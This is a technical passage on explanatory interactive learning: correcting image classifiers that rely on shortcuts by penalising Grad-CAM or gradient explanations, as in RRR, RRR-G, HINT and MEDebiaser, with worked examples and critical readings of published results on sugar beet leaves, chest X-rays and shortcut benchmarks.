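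A very simple classifier shows why this can work. Suppose that $h$ is 1 if a photograph contains a horse and 0 otherwise, that $t$ is 1 if it carries a source tag, and that the classifier answers "horse" whenever

$$0.2h + 0.9t - 0.5 > 0$$

A horse with a tag scores 0.6, so the classifier gets it right and training has little to correct. The counterexample without the tag scores −0.3, so the classifier's reliance on the tag now produces an error, which ordinary training can reduce by giving the horse more weight.

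Teso and Kersting give a more general argument for linear classifiers that must score every training example above some margin. Two copies $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ that only just reach the margin have the same score, so the classifier's weights $w$ satisfy

$$w \cdot (\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2) = 0$$

The copies differ only in the marked region, so the weighted differences in that region must sum to zero. With enough different random fillings, this is possible only if the region's weights are all zero.

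The argument covers only copies that lie on the margin. Removing the tag also leaves a gap in the training set, which now contains horses with and without tags but still no tagged photographs of anything else. A classifier with a weight of 1.0 for the horse and 0.9 for the tag would label these photographs correctly, with scores of 1.4 for tagged horses, 0.5 for untagged horses and −0.5 for untagged cars. But it would give a tagged car a score of 0.4 and label it a horse. Pasting the tag onto cars during training would close this gap, and Schramowski and colleagues mention adding such artefacts to other classes as an alternative.

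If the software covers every tag with the same grey box, the box may become a new shortcut because it appears only in photographs of horses. Random fillings or pieces of other photographs make this less likely. The expert must also mark the whole cue. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a copy that still contains part of the cue reinforces the shortcut.

Counterexamples work with any model and any explanation method. CAIPI used LIME, which hides parts of an input at random and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. An expert could mark regions on a Grad-CAM heatmap instead, because training uses only the altered images.

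### Penalising gradients in a marked region

The other approach changes the loss instead of the images. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) was motivated by cases like a model that predicted readmission risk for patients with pneumonia. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. An expert who knows this is medically wrong can't express that by correcting labels.

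Their method, right for the right reasons (RRR), lets the expert mark inputs as irrelevant. For an image, the expert's mask has a value $m_d$ of 1 at every irrelevant pixel $d$ and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

$$-\log p_c + \lambda \sum_d \left( m_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k \right)^2$$

plus a common term that keeps the network's weights small. The first part is the usual classification loss, which Ross and colleagues call "right answers". The second part, "right reasons", is the explanation loss. It measures how sensitive the output is to each marked pixel $x_d$, squares the result and adds it up. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

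The penalty uses the gradient of the sum of all classes' log probabilities, which Ross and colleagues found slightly more stable than the gradient of one class. With two classes, this gradient equals $1 - 2p$ times the gradient of the difference between their scores, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. The factor is zero at a probability of 50% and −0.9 at 95%. The penalty therefore acts mainly on confident predictions, which suits cases where a shortcut has made the network confident in a correct label.

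Ross and colleagues also considered making the gradients large in relevant regions, but decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large they should be, and because a confident network's gradients should often be small. For two classes, the gradient of the probability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at a probability of 50% to less than 0.05 at 95%. A small gradient over the horse could therefore mean that the network recognises it easily.

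The expert doesn't have to mark every image. An empty mask makes the penalty zero, so the network learns only from that image's label. But a few masks can have too little effect when most images are unmarked. In a test by Ross and colleagues, either of two rules gave the right label for tiny coloured pictures. Without masks, the network always learned the same rule. They had to mark about 1,000 pictures, 5% of the dataset, to make it learn the other. Only 50 were needed when every batch (the small group of examples used for each training step) included marked pictures.

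When the expert can't say in advance which inputs are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks. After each one, the software marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and the next network has to find another way to get the labels right. The series ends when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. Instead of drawing masks, the expert can then compare the networks and choose the one whose predictions rest on the best reasons.

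### Moving the penalty to the last convolutional layer

Schramowski and colleagues used a penalty on pixel gradients to correct a network that relied on the source tag in horse photographs. For the sugar beet leaves, they moved the penalty to the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM usually explains. The formula is almost the same, but it uses the gradient with respect to the feature maps instead of the pixels. They also gave each class its own weight in the loss because only 504 of the 2,410 samples came from healthy plants.

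Friedrich and colleagues call this variant RRR-G, but they define it differently, as a penalty on the normalised heatmap itself:

$$E_{\text{RRR-G}} = \sum_{i,j} \left( m_{ij}\, \hat{L}_{ij} \right)^2$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap after rescaling, and $m_{ij}$ is 1 in the cells that the expert has marked as irrelevant.

Consider a photograph with a horse at the top left and a source tag at the bottom right. The expert marks the tag's cell. The heatmap and the mask are

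$$\hat{L} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.2 \\ 0.0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad m = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the bottom-right cell counts, so the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36. It would fall to zero if the heat on the tag disappeared.

Penalising gradients and penalising the heatmap can have different effects, even at the same layer. Suppose an expert marks the bottom-right corner of a photograph that has no tag. A feature map that detects tags is zero there, so it adds no heat and RRR-G has nothing to penalise. The gradient may still be large, because it measures what would happen if a tag appeared. A gradient penalty can therefore reduce the network's reliance on tags even when the photograph has none.

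A gradient penalty also applies to negative evidence. If a tag lowers the score for "car", the gradient at the tag is negative, but squaring it gives a positive penalty. Grad-CAM's ReLU removes such evidence from the heatmap for "car" before RRR-G can penalise it.

The heatmap penalty has an advantage over penalising the gradients alone in networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. In these networks, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so penalising it in the bottom-right corner also penalises it over the horse. The result depends only on how many cells are marked. The heatmap still differs from cell to cell because Grad-CAM multiplies the gradients by the feature maps, so RRR-G can treat the tag and the horse differently. VGG-16, which Schramowski and colleagues used for their colour images of leaves, doesn't have this problem because it has separate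 weights for each position.

In VGG-16, however, averaging the gradients can highlight a region that later layers ignore. Training would then have to remove highlighting that never affected the score, and might damage something useful in the process.

Rescaling adds another complication. Before rescaling, the heatmap in the example might have been

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 0.4 \\ 0.0 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

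If training raised the top-left value from 2.0 to 6.0 and left the rest unchanged, the tag's value after rescaling would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 and the penalty from 0.36 to 0.04, even though the tag would still add as much to the score as before. Without rescaling, raising another value couldn't lower the penalty, but the penalty would vary with the overall size of the scores, which differs between images and networks.

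### Losses that reward the right region

A penalty on irrelevant regions doesn't specify what the network should use. If the heat in the example moved from the tag to a fence at the top right, the penalty would be zero. Several methods therefore compare the heatmap with a mask of the relevant region.

The simplest comparison is the mean squared difference:

$$E_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \hat{L}_{ij} - t_{ij} \right)^2$$

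where $Z$ is the number of cells and $t_{ij}$ is 1 in relevant cells and 0 elsewhere. For the same heatmap and a mask that covers only the horse at the top left,

$$t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_{\text{match}} = \frac{0^2 + 0.2^2 + 0^2 + 0.6^2}{4} = 0.10$$

The tag accounts for 0.09 of this and the small amount of heat at the top right for 0.01. Moving the heat from the tag to the fence would no longer help, because with 0.6 at the top right and zero at the bottom right, the loss would still be 0.09.

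With this loss, the expert also has to decide which parts of the object the network should use, and to judge that all of them should be equally hot. Suppose that the horse's legs extend into the bottom-left cell and the expert includes them in the mask. The network puts no heat there, so the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.35. A network that recognises horses by their heads is not making a mistake, but this loss penalises it if the mask covers the whole horse.

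Friedrich and colleagues note that wrong reasons are usually easier to identify than right ones. Schramowski and colleagues likewise recommend removing wrong reasons when experts are unsure about the right ones, as with infected leaves that show no symptoms. An expert could mark the agar as a wrong reason without knowing what an early infection looks like.

Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) was an early method of this kind, but it compares rankings instead of values. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues developed it in *Taking a HINT* (2019) for networks that answer questions about pictures. Such networks often rely on the question alone, for example by answering "yellow" whenever they are asked the colour of bananas. The network they used receives a picture as a set of regions, most of which contain an object.

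HINT gives each region two scores, one from people and one from the network. The human scores come from an earlier experiment in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. If $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average human attention inside a region and $E_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it, the region's score is

$$s = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

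A region with an average of 0.8 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.8. The network's score for the region is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region. HINT uses the correct answer even if the network gave a different one, because it is unclear what would count as good evidence for a wrong answer.

The human scores lie between 0 and 1, while gradients can take any value, so HINT compares only the order of the regions. For each pair of regions that the network ranks differently from people, the loss adds the difference between the network's two scores. Suppose people give a bat, a ball and the crowd scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the network's scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Only the bat and the ball are in the wrong order, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The loss is zero once the order is right, and the bat and the ball don't have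 to be equally important.

The network in these experiments also has an attention mechanism, which assigns each region a weight before the later layers process it. The paper argues that training these weights to match human attention, though simpler, is not enough, because the later layers can still rely on the question instead of the picture. The gradient of the answer's score takes those layers into account.

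Later work often uses "HINT" for a different loss. Friedrich and colleagues replace the ranking with the squared difference between the rescaled Grad-CAM heatmap and the expert's mask. This is easier to apply to ordinary classifiers, but it lacks the ranking's tolerance. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes GRADIA, another system in this family, as using people's adjustments to a model's attention to balance the accuracy of its predictions against that of its attention.

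### Training through a heatmap

All of these losses require gradients of gradients. Training needs to know how the loss changes with each of the network's weights. A Grad-CAM heatmap is a sum of feature maps $A^k$ multiplied by $\alpha^c_k$, so a change in some weight $\theta$ affects it in two ways:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\left(\alpha^c_k A^k\right) = \frac{\partial \alpha^c_k}{\partial \theta} A^k + \alpha^c_k \frac{\partial A^k}{\partial \theta}$$

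But $\alpha^c_k$ is already an average of gradients, so its own rate of change is a second derivative:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha^c_k}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial^2 y^c}{\partial \theta\, \partial A^k_{ij}}$$

For example, a network might have one feature map with a single cell of value $A = 2$, and a score of $y = vA$ with $v = 0.3$. The gradient of the score with respect to the feature map is $v$, so the cell's heat is $vA = 0.6$. Without rescaling, the penalty on this cell is the heat squared, $(vA)^2 = 0.36$. The derivative of the penalty with respect to $v$ is $2vA^2 = 2.4$. A training step of 0.05 times this derivative lowers $v$ to 0.18, the heat to 0.36 and the penalty to about 0.13. Training could also have lowered the heat by reducing $A$.

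Common software can compute second derivatives automatically, but this takes time. Friedrich and colleagues measured the time on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner, whose shade revealed the label in the training images. They trained a small convolutional network for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. The table also lists the values of $\lambda$ that worked best on the digits and on pictures of clothing with the same kind of square.

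| Method | What the expert marks | Training time on digits | Best $\lambda$, digits | Best $\lambda$, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 96 seconds | – | – |
| Counterexamples | Irrelevant region | 178 seconds | – | – |
| RRR on pixel gradients | Irrelevant region | 492 seconds | 10 | 100 |
| RRR-G on the heatmap | Irrelevant region | 291 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| HINT with squared differences | Relevant region | 286 seconds | 1,000 | 0.1 |

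Training with counterexamples took almost twice as long as ordinary training because they doubled the number of images. The two methods based on Grad-CAM took about three times as long, and RRR about five times. RRR is probably slower than those two because it computes gradients all the way back to the pixels, while Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer.

The loss can only compare a heatmap and a mask of the same size, so it is simpler to shrink the expert's mask to the heatmap's grid. Enlarging the heatmap instead would add no information.

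This can be a problem for small marks. On VGG-16's grid of 16-pixel cells, a source tag of 48 by 10 pixels fills 62.5% of each of three cells if it lies within one row. Marking every cell more than half full would give a three-cell mask. But if the tag straddles two rows evenly, it fills only about 31% of each of six cells, and the same rule would delete the expert's mark entirely. Marking every cell the tag touches avoids this, but rules out up to three times the tag's area, including any nearby part of the horse.

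Ross and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ so that the classification loss and the explanation loss are similar in size. If the network gives "horse" a probability of 95%, the classification loss is about 0.05. With a penalty of 0.36, a $\lambda$ of about 0.14 would make the two equal. They used a $\lambda$ of 1,000 for most of their experiments because squared pixel gradients are much smaller than squared heatmap values.

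The rule gives only a starting point. In the table, the best value for HINT differs by a factor of 10,000 between two datasets with the same image size and the same kind of shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues chose each value by trying a wide range and keeping the one that gave the highest accuracy on test images where the shade of the square was random. They point out that such images may not be available for a real dataset.

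Schramowski and colleagues had none for the leaves when they chose $\lambda$, so they looked at the heatmaps instead. They chose $\lambda = 20$ for a network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. For the network trained on colour images, they tried values from 0.1 to 1,000 and found none that gave acceptable heatmaps in every run. Choosing $\lambda$ by eye favours whichever value produces the most convincing heatmaps, so those heatmaps aren't independent evidence that the correction worked.

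A large $\lambda$ can also make training collapse. Friedrich and colleagues found that some networks fell back to random guessing when the explanation loss was much larger than the classification loss. They prevented this by capping the explanation loss.

### What a physician does in MEDebiaser

Most of this work used simulated experts or ready-made masks. The MEDebiaser system lets physicians make the corrections themselves. Shi and colleagues first interviewed five physicians and four engineers. One physician said she had no way to fix the errors she spotted in a model's results. Another said he would trust a model only when its judgements matched his own.

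The system is for images that can have several labels at once, such as chest X-rays. In one dataset Shi and colleagues used, the most common of 14 findings has nearly 20,000 images and the rarest has 227. Some findings often occur together, so a network may learn to predict one from signs of another.

A physician first uploads images. A table shows how common each label is, and a diagram shows which labels occur together. The physician then chooses a convolutional network from a list and starts training it. They can leave the technical settings at their defaults. The network computes a separate probability for each label, so an X-ray can receive a high probability for two diseases at once.

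The physician then selects a label and sees Grad-CAM heatmaps for it on the validation images, which the network hasn't trained on. A symbol shows whether the network got the label right. If the heatmap looks reasonable, the physician accepts it with a click, and the system saves the hot region as a mask for the next round of training. If not, another click opens the image for correction. Training is meant to preserve accepted heatmaps, so a physician who accepts one that looks plausible but is unfaithful has approved a misleading target.

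The physician can sort the images in three ways to find likely errors:

- Prediction accuracy puts images first if the network had little confidence in the correct label.
- Heatmap concentration measures whether the heat is focused or spread out. A diffuse heatmap suggests that the network has not settled on a particular region.
- Co-occurrence dependency is meant to find labels that the network may confuse because they often appear together.

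The first two rankings would probably not bring a source tag to the physician's attention. A network that relies on the tag would be confident, and its heatmap would be concentrated in one corner, so such images would come near the end of both lists. These rankings are better suited to the problem Shi and colleagues set out to solve, poor learning of rare and overlapping findings, than to finding hidden shortcuts.

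The third ranking has a problem of its own. If label $c$ appears together with label $j$ in $M_{cj}$ images, its score is

$$\text{dependency}_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} \frac{1}{M_{cj} + 0.01}}{\sum_{k} \frac{1}{M_{ck} + 0.01}}$$

where $P$ contains the labels that appear with $c$ more often than some threshold. Shi and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as a high risk of confusion. But take a disease that appears 100 times with one other disease and once with a third. With a threshold of 10, only the first pair counts in the numerator, and the score is about 0.01, even though the disease is closely tied to another. The fractions give rare pairs the most weight, and the threshold then removes those pairs from the numerator only.

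The physician corrects a heatmap by clicking around a region to draw a polygon. Shi and colleagues compared five ways of marking images and chose polygons as a compromise between precision and ease of use. An image with several labels can have a different polygon for each. The polygon has to mark where the heat should be, because the system trains the network with the mean squared difference between the heatmap and the polygon's mask. It adds this difference to a classification loss and adjusts the balance according to how common each label is.

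Shi and colleagues contrast MEDebiaser with earlier systems for guiding a network's attention, which in their view often require physicians to manipulate an abstract representation of the network's focus. In the attention branch network, for example, users edit the attention map directly. A physician using MEDebiaser draws on the X-ray in a familiar way, and the software translates the drawing into a target for the heatmap. Physicians need less training to do this, but they don't see what the resulting target requires. A physician may draw a polygon around a lung only to mean "look here", but the loss penalizes any heatmap that isn't uniformly hot inside the polygon and blank outside it.

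After the physician has corrected some images, another click starts fine-tuning, which continues training the existing network. The system then shows heatmaps for a set of test images, with one column for each round, so that the physician can see how they have changed. A green or red border marks each prediction as right or wrong, and a chart shows how many predictions were right after each round. Engineers can open another panel with standard measures of accuracy. Shi and colleagues gave engineers this role because a physician might be satisfied with a network's heatmaps even if the network had become worse at its task.

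The physician then either corrects more images and starts another round or decides that the network is good enough. The test images become less independent over time because, although the network never trains on them, the physician sees them after every round and may keep correcting until the results look right. A fair final test would need images that nobody had looked at during the process.

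## Does correcting the heatmap correct the network?

After a correction, researchers can check whether the heat has left the region that the expert ruled out, and whether the network still gives the right answers when the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The first check is easy, but the second gives better evidence because training has just optimised the heatmap. The second check requires a test set in which the shortcut is absent, random or reversed, and real datasets seldom come with one.

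### Sugar beet leaves

The sugar beet study by Schramowski and colleagues tested a correction that a domain expert made after looking at Grad-CAM heatmaps. The task was to tell healthy leaves from leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers trained one network on hyperspectral images and another on colour images from the same recordings.

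They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a network's accuracy on healthy samples and its accuracy on infected samples. A network that called every leaf infected would be right for 79% of the samples but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The hyperspectral network reached 99% and the colour network 89%. The researchers were suspicious of the 99% because the task was so difficult.

Grouping the hyperspectral network's heatmaps with a version of SpRAy showed one strategy for each class. The heat covered large areas of the leaf for healthy samples but lay on the agar for infected ones, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar carried information about the label because it reflected light differently under infected leaves than under healthy ones.

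After the plant physiologist ruled out the background as evidence, the researchers retrained the network from the same starting weights with a gradient penalty at the last convolutional layer. The new heatmaps highlighted only the leaf, and for infected samples often the spots. Accuracy on the original test samples fell to 95%.

Those samples lay on the same agar, which gave clues to the correct label, so a network could still score better by using it. To remove the shortcut, the researchers filled the background of every test sample with a uniform value. They tried two values, both averages taken from the data.

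| Test samples | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Filled with the average of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Filled with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

With the second filling, the uncorrected network did no better than chance, while the corrected one was right 82% of the time. This is good evidence that the correction changed what the network used, not just its heatmaps.

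The table also shows the limits of those heatmaps. A uniform background is the same for healthy and infected samples, so the 81% that the uncorrected network achieved with the first filling must have come from the leaf. It had been using the leaf all along, although its heatmaps for infected samples marked the agar. The corrected network's accuracy fell from 95% to 87% with one filling and 82% with the other, although the leaves were identical, so it still depended on the background in some way that the new heatmaps didn't show. This dependence isn't necessarily the old shortcut, because a uniform background looks like nothing in the training data and may reduce accuracy for that reason alone.

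The correction failed for the colour network. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and its heatmaps still highlighted some of the background. The researchers attribute this to the images. After the correction, Grad-CAM heatmaps for the hyperspectral network showed that it relied mainly on wavelengths that the colour images don't contain. The colour network therefore had less evidence to use when the correction discouraged it from relying on the background.

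Since the expert's input amounted to one rule for every image, blanking out the background before training would be a simpler way to apply it. Schramowski and colleagues argue that XIL has an advantage over such preprocessing because users can explore what the network has learned and don't need to know the right reasons beforehand. That is a good reason to look at the heatmaps, which is how the researchers discovered the problem with the agar, but a weaker reason to make the correction through them.

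### Results on ordinary test images

A change in accuracy is hard to interpret without a shortcut-free test set. Schramowski and colleagues, for example, trained VGG-16 on 1,470 photographs of horses, cats, birds, buses and dogs. To stop the network relying on a source tag in the horse photographs, they penalised pixel gradients instead of using Grad-CAM. After the correction, the saliency maps no longer marked the tag, and accuracy on 782 test photographs fell from 78% to 73%.

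Some loss was to be expected, because the tag still predicted "horse" in the test photographs. But five percentage points correspond to about 39 photographs. If a fifth of the test set showed horses and a fifth of those carried the tag, only about 31 photographs were tagged. Failing on all of them would not explain the whole loss, so the penalty probably also caused errors on photographs without the tag.

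Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. They selected 1,830 photographs of single people, half labelled male and half female, and trained EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, to predict the label. The researchers simulated human feedback by using ready-made outlines of the people and treating everything outside them as irrelevant. Each round of correction used five images that the network either was uncertain about or had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence.

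The table shows some of their results. Overlap is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the heatmap and the outline, divided by the sum of the two areas.

| Correction | Images chosen | Accuracy | Overlap with the person | Heat on the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.58% | 0.316 | 74% |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | Uncertain | 68.42% | 0.301 | 69% |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | Confident | 71.12% | 0.328 | 67% |
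| Counterexamples, 1 copy | Uncertain | 75.42% | 0.343 | 70% |
| Counterexamples, 5 copies | Confident | 66.10% | 0.502 | 58% |

RRR with Grad-CAM lowered accuracy by three to six points and hardly changed the overlap. Counterexamples could shift the heatmap much further, but the version with the highest overlap also lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Nobody can tell from an ordinary test set whether the lost accuracy had depended on background cues or whether the corrections made the network worse at recognising people.

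RRR worked better with images the network was confident about than with those it was uncertain about. This fits the concern that active learning rarely reveals shortcuts because it usually picks uncertain images.

Satriani and colleagues also report that most corrections made the network fairer, because its errors were more evenly divided between men and women. The numbers are too small to support this. Men accounted for 46.2% of the errors before correction and 47.4% after RRR with Grad-CAM and confident images, a shift of about one photograph in the stated test set of 257. The test set may have been even smaller, since the paper's three sets leave out 118 images, and the original accuracy of 74.58% equals 88 out of 118 but no whole number out of 257. The network also made more errors overall after this correction. On 257 images, it would have misclassified about 30 men and 35 women before,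 and about 35 men and 39 women after.

Shi and colleagues evaluated MEDebiaser, their system for physicians, and found gains on ordinary test images. They used about a tenth of a large chest X-ray dataset and set aside a tenth of that for testing. Physicians reviewed the network's heatmaps and predictions, then drew polygons on 100 images, chosen with a focus on pleural thickening, a rare finding that the network often got wrong. The researchers fine-tuned the network on these images with and without the heatmap loss. They also tried fine-tuning with 50 images and with randomly chosen images.

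| Fine-tuning | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.129 | 0.306 |
| 100 chosen images, labels only | 0.613 | 0.140 | 0.320 |
| 100 chosen images, labels and polygons | 0.675 | 0.160 | 0.375 |
| 50 chosen images, labels and polygons | 0.620 | 0.138 | 0.312 |
| 100 random images, labels and polygons | 0.631 | 0.141 | 0.323 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Precision is the share of flagged X-rays that have the finding, and recall is the share of X-rays with the finding that the network flags.

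The comparison with labels only separates the effect of the polygons from that of further training on the same images. AUC rose only when the network also trained on the polygons. Even so, 84% of the X-rays that the corrected network flagged did not have the finding. Shi and colleagues give a single figure for each condition and do not indicate how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

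The choice of images raises a more serious doubt. The physicians chose the 100 images after reviewing heatmaps for both the validation set and the test set, and the description of the experiment doesn't rule out that some came from the test set. If some did, the network was tested on images it had already trained on. The network trained with labels only would have had the same advantage, and its AUC did not rise, but a polygon on a test image could help more than the label alone.

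In a separate user study, six ear, nose and throat physicians each worked with an engineer to correct a network for 3,084 endoscopic images of ears. Shi and colleagues conclude from their two evaluations that MEDebiaser reduces bias and makes collaboration more efficient. A study of six pairs can show whether physicians can use the system, but it is a small sample for estimating how much their corrections improve a network.

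### Tests with a random shortcut

Artificial shortcuts allow better tests. Schramowski and colleagues trained a simple network on the clothing pictures with a square in the corner, whose shade reveals the label in training but is random in the test pictures. Adding three counterexamples per picture lowered accuracy on the training pictures from 97% to 92%, which alone would have made the correction look harmful, but raised accuracy on the test pictures from 48% to 85%.

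Friedrich and colleagues recorded accuracy on such test images and how much heat fell on the square, for the clothing pictures and the handwritten digits. The table shows four of their six methods, all with heat measured by Grad-CAM.

| Training | Accuracy, digits | Heat on square, digits | Accuracy, clothing | Heat on square, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no squares | 98.8% | – | 89.1% | – |
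| Ordinary, with squares | 78.9% | 38.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 14.7% | 87.7% | 24.4% |
| RRR on pixel gradients | 98.8% | 13.3% | 89.4% | 24.2% |
| RRR-G on the heatmap | 97.4% | 1.5% | 78.6% | 4.6% |
| HINT with squared differences | 96.6% | 46.8% | 58.2% | 27.8% |

All four methods worked on the digits. RRR and counterexamples did about as well as training on images that had never contained a square. RRR-G recovered most of the lost accuracy on both datasets, which shows that a correction through Grad-CAM can work. The conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by accuracy on test images of this kind.

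The amount of heat on the square is a poor guide to which networks had stopped relying on that square. On the clothing pictures, the network trained with RRR-G had almost no heat there, but it was nearly 11 points less accurate than the one trained with RRR, which had five times as much. HINT raised accuracy on the digits by almost 18 points even though the heat on the square increased, and on the clothing pictures the heat decreased but accuracy did not improve.

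RRR-G reached only 90.2% accuracy on the clothing training pictures, compared with 98.7% for RRR, so its penalty seems to have made the task itself harder to learn. Part of RRR-G's shortfall on clothing may therefore be unrelated to the square.

Friedrich and colleagues also drew saliency maps with methods other than the one used in training, and found that each correction worked best on the kind of map used in training. After RRR on the clothing pictures, the figure for the square was 0.0% with pixel gradients but still 27.4% with LIME. Comparing maps this way is an easy safeguard, because the expert has reason to doubt a correction if the heat disappears only from the kind of map that training penalised.

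The same comparison included ISIC19, a collection of real skin images, some of which contain coloured patches. RRR-G reduced Grad-CAM's heat on the patches from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues take the drop in heat as proof that the correction is useful despite the unchanged accuracy. That conclusion assumes the heatmaps are faithful, which is the point in question. The network may have replaced the patches with something equally predictive, may never have depended on them much, or may still be using them.

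### How a shortcut can survive

Training can lower an explanation loss without making the network rely any less on the source tag, and small examples show how.

Take a network that adds up the cells of one feature map to get the horse score. For a photograph with a horse at the top left and a tag at the bottom right, the map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 5, and Grad-CAM puts most of the heat on the tag. A car with the same tag scores 3 for "horse". The expert marks the bottom-right cell as irrelevant. If training removed the 3, the correction would be genuine. But the earlier layers can also move the response to the tag into another cell, because a cell's receptive field extends far beyond the patch it covers on the display. The map for the horse photograph would then be

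$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All the heat now lies on the horse and the penalty is zero, but the score is still 5. The tagged car still scores 3. The classification loss is the same as before, so training does not favor the genuine correction.

Networks without pooling allow another escape, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each feature map. Suppose that one map detects tags and has a value of 2 at the bottom right, where the gradient is 1.5. The tag adds 3 to the score. At first, the gradients in the other cells are zero:

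$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average gradient is 0.375, so the tag's cell has a heat of 0.75. Training can now change the three unused gradients:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average gradient is zero, so the heat disappears, although the tag still adds 3 to the score. If tags always appear in the same corner, the other three cells of this map are zero in every training photograph, so changing their gradients does not reduce accuracy on those photographs.

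A gradient can also be zero because a function has levelled off. Suppose the layers above add 3 to the score whenever the tag detector's output exceeds 0.5, and that output is 1. A small change in the output then has no effect on the score. Grad-CAM therefore gives the detector's map a weight of zero, and a penalty on the gradient at that layer is also zero, even though cutting the tag out of the photograph would lower the score by 3.

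How often training takes one of these routes is an open question. None of the experiments above demonstrates one directly, although the sugar beet network that reacted to the background without showing heat there is consistent with one. The examples show why a corrected heatmap is weaker evidence than an untouched one. Training has pushed the corrected heatmap towards the expert's opinion, so a good match may mean only that training met its target. In each example, pasting the tag onto a car would expose the fault, because that test depends only on the network's answers.

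### Does it matter what the expert marks?

The medical imaging paper *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) studied methods that use expert masks during training to make networks ignore misleading features. The methods improved accuracy when the test images differed systematically from the training images. But the researchers found no strong correspondence between how far the saliency maps moved towards the expert-marked features and how well the network generalised. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image, and they question the usefulness of both the masks and the maps.

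If the improvement doesn't depend on making the heatmap highlight the right region, it may come from the penalty itself. Any extra constraint can keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, even one that has little to do with the task.

Friedrich and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing the correct masks with arbitrary ones, which should bring no improvement if a method relies on the expert's feedback. For RRR, accuracy on the digits rose by 3.3 points with arbitrary masks and 19.9 with correct ones, so most of its benefit came from the content of the masks. CDEP, which penalises a region's contribution as estimated by another explanation method, gained 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so the researchers doubt its reliability. For RRR-G, arbitrary masks lowered accuracy on the digits by 4.2 points but raised it on the clothing pictures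 by 7.9, more than a third of the 20.3 points gained with correct masks.

Results from *CAMAL* (2026) also support part of the objection. Hundal and colleagues trained their networks for ultrasounds, pets and flowers with a penalty based on accurate outlines, with one based on CLIP's rough regions, and with no penalty, then compared their accuracy. With the outlines, the penalty is the average heat outside the object minus the average heat inside it.

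Training with accurate outlines greatly increased overlap. On the flowers, MaxViT, a network that combines convolution with attention, produced heatmaps whose intersection over union with the outlines was 72.3% when it was trained on them and 11.5% when it was trained with CLIP's regions. Its accuracy was 98.8% with the outlines and 98.6% with CLIP's regions. Across all 18 combinations of network and dataset, the networks trained with accurate outlines were more accurate in only half.

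Training with either kind of penalty often worked better than training without one. With accurate outlines, mean accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations, although some differences were tiny. ConvNeXt's mean accuracy on the ultrasounds rose from 71.9% to 83.8%. Hundal and colleagues conclude that guidance can help a network generalise no matter how researchers obtain the regions, and that its main benefit may be better heatmaps. When they applied the method to agents playing four scenarios based on the computer game Doom, the heatmaps overlapped far more with the right objects, but the agents' scores did not improve reliably.

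These test sets came from the same collections as the training images, so they can't show whether the outlines removed any shortcuts. If the backgrounds predicted the labels in both sets, a network that learned to ignore them would be no more accurate on the test images. The results fit Viviano and colleagues' finding that overlap and accuracy don't necessarily rise together, but they don't show whether expert marks help when a shortcut stops predicting the label.

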